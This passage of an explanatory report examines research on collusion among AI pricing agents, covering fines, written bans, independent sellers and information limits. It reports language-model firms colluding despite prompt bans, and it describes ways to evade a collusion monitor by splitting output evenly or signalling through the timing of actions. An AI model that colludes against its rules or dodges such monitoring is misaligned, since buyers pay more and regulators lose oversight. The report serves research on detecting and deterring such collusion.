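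Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions. In one, the firms had no rules. In another, their prompts prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, a simple program checked the public output figures for signs of collusion, such as a firm specializing in one product. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could suspend the firm. Each round, both firms received a notice of their own status and their rival's.

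Such fines deter collusion if the chance of a fine times its size is at least the gain from colluding. The gain here is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 per round. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, which deters collusion only if the program imposes it at least 57% of the time. A 100% fine needs to be imposed only about 20% of the time.

The collusion score in the table runs from 0 to 4, where 4 means severe collusion. It measures how far firms specialized in a product and dominated it, compared with the Nash equilibrium.

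| | No rules | Written ban | Warnings and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

Warnings and fines lowered the score for all three models and for all three pairs of different models. The written ban reduced collusion between Grok-4 Fast firms but increased it between GPT-5 Mini firms. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a prohibition does not bind an agent under pressure to maximize profit. The prompt still included an instruction to maximize long-run profit, and there was no penalty for breaking the ban. The ban also included an instruction to choose the quantities that maximized the firm's own profit,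 so a firm with a cheaper product might think that specializing in it complied with the ban.

Firms in the third condition received regular feedback and a specific instruction to diversify across products as well as fines, so the comparison does not show that the fines caused the difference. Cahyono found that a message naming the violation can reduce collusion more than the penalty alone. Researchers could measure the effect of the fines by sending firms the same notices without fining them.

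The program also fined the same patterns that the study used to measure collusion. Firms could therefore restrict output without being fined or measured as colluding, as long as they split each product evenly. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would again be 70 and each would earn 1,500, more than the 1,444 it earns in the Nash equilibrium, yet the study's measure would show no evidence of collusion. Profits were 16% lower with fines than with no rules, but this does not prove that buyers paid less, because the fines themselves reduce profits.

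The threat of fines did not usually prevent collusion from starting either. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. About a quarter of the runs still ended with strong or severe collusion.

Outside a simulation, it is also unclear whom to punish. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but tracing an AI agent's conduct to a particular part of its training is very difficult. A developer can also change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name, and nobody has settled how different a model must be to count as new. Penalties that are too broad may stop agents from cooperating even where cooperation is useful.

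### One independent seller

A company or regulator could instead keep at least one participant out of the collusion. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies when this is enough. In its model, N sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, at prices from 0 to 1. The seller with the lowest price wins the whole market each round. All sellers start with AI agents that sustain a high price, and then one switches to setting prices by hand.

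They assume this person follows a no-regret strategy, where regret is how much less a seller earns than the best fixed price would have earned. Suppose prices move in steps of 0.1, and over four rounds the cheapest rival charges 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A constant price of 0.9 would have won two rounds and earned 1.8, while 0.4 would have won all four and earned 1.6. The best fixed price is therefore 0.9, and a seller that earned 1.5 has a regret of 0.3. Under a no-regret strategy, average regret per round shrinks toward zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

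To see why such a seller lowers the price, suppose it earned an equal share of the collusive profit, 1/N per round. The original strategies were an equilibrium, so it cannot gain by switching, and it still earns at most about 1/N. Because it has almost no regret, no constant price would have earned it more than that either. A constant price of p earns p in every round in which all rivals charge more than p. The share of such rounds can therefore be at most 1/(Np). Adding up this limit over all prices from 0 to 1 gives the highest possible average for the rivals' lowest price:

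1/N + (1/N) ln N = (1 + ln N)/N.

The market price cannot exceed the rivals' lowest price. Its upper limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove that a limit of the same order applies whenever the seller that switches earned no more than the median profit, and that collusion can be designed to keep prices that high. One independent seller therefore does little to hold down prices in a market with two firms, but a lot in a market with many.

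Several independent sellers lower the price much faster. With M sellers, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), which is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. This limit applies whatever strategies the other sellers use.

Making one seller price independently can still leave the price close to 1 in two ways. If the seller with the highest profit switches, the others may still deter each other from cutting prices. If the remaining AI agents know which seller has switched, they can adopt a new equilibrium that keeps the price high. A regulator might therefore want to hide which seller is independent, although the agents could perhaps infer this from its prices.

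The result is a mathematical proof, and people may not follow no-regret strategies. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents, and another in which prices were lower in markets with both people and AI agents than in markets with only people. In the closest test with language models, Keppo and colleagues paired one with a Q-learner in a market, and prices ended only slightly above the competitive level.

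A regulator could also set a standard for every seller's algorithm. Ordinary no-regret learning is too weak, because *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that two sellers who both meet that standard can sustain very high prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes the stricter regret test used in Hartline's audit. A regulator can apply this test to sales data without seeing the algorithm's code.

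*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) emphasizes that both sellers in a two-seller market have to pass the test. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if only the first seller uses an algorithm that passes, the second has a strong incentive to choose an algorithm that raises prices for both.

### Changing who knows what

Colluders need to notice when one of them cheats, so a platform can try to make cheating harder for them to detect. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests three ways to do this. A platform could give each agent a different part of the available information, so that none can be sure whether another has cheated or merely knows something different. It could report rivals' conduct late or only as totals. Or it could give agents temporary names, so that they cannot form lasting partnerships.

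Authorities already use similar measures against collusion between people. In sealed-bid auctions, a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing in time to respond. In 2016, the European Commission closed a case against container shipping companies without a fine after they agreed to stop announcing future price increases that they were not committed to.

The best evidence that limiting sellers' information works on AI agents is Keppo and colleagues' experiment, in which prices were lower when only one seller saw its rival's prices. The effect was weaker with a second model, and nobody has tested delays or temporary names as carefully.

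Withholding information can also backfire. In Wang and Ye's simulations, patient sellers earned more when they did not know the level of demand. A platform should therefore distinguish data that help agents catch cheating, such as a rival's prices, from data about the market, such as demand. Sometimes providing more information works better, as it did when Cahyono's checkers could exchange complete logs.

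Splitting information can also make honest agents worse at their work, as Anthropic's experiment with divided facts showed. Restrictions can interfere with other remedies too. According to the survey, agents that cannot communicate freely may find it harder to report collusion, and scattered records make monitoring more expensive. Temporary names would undermine fines and reputations unless the platform could still link each name to its agent. Agents may also find other ways to signal, such as the timing or order of their actions.

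None of these trials tested fixed-price delegation, which contract theorists recommend. Under this arrangement, a principal pays a group of agents a fixed total and lets them divide the work and the money. There appears to be no published trial of it with AI agents. Researchers could test it by giving language models private costs and a chat channel, then comparing what a buyer pays under a fixed price and in an ordinary auction.
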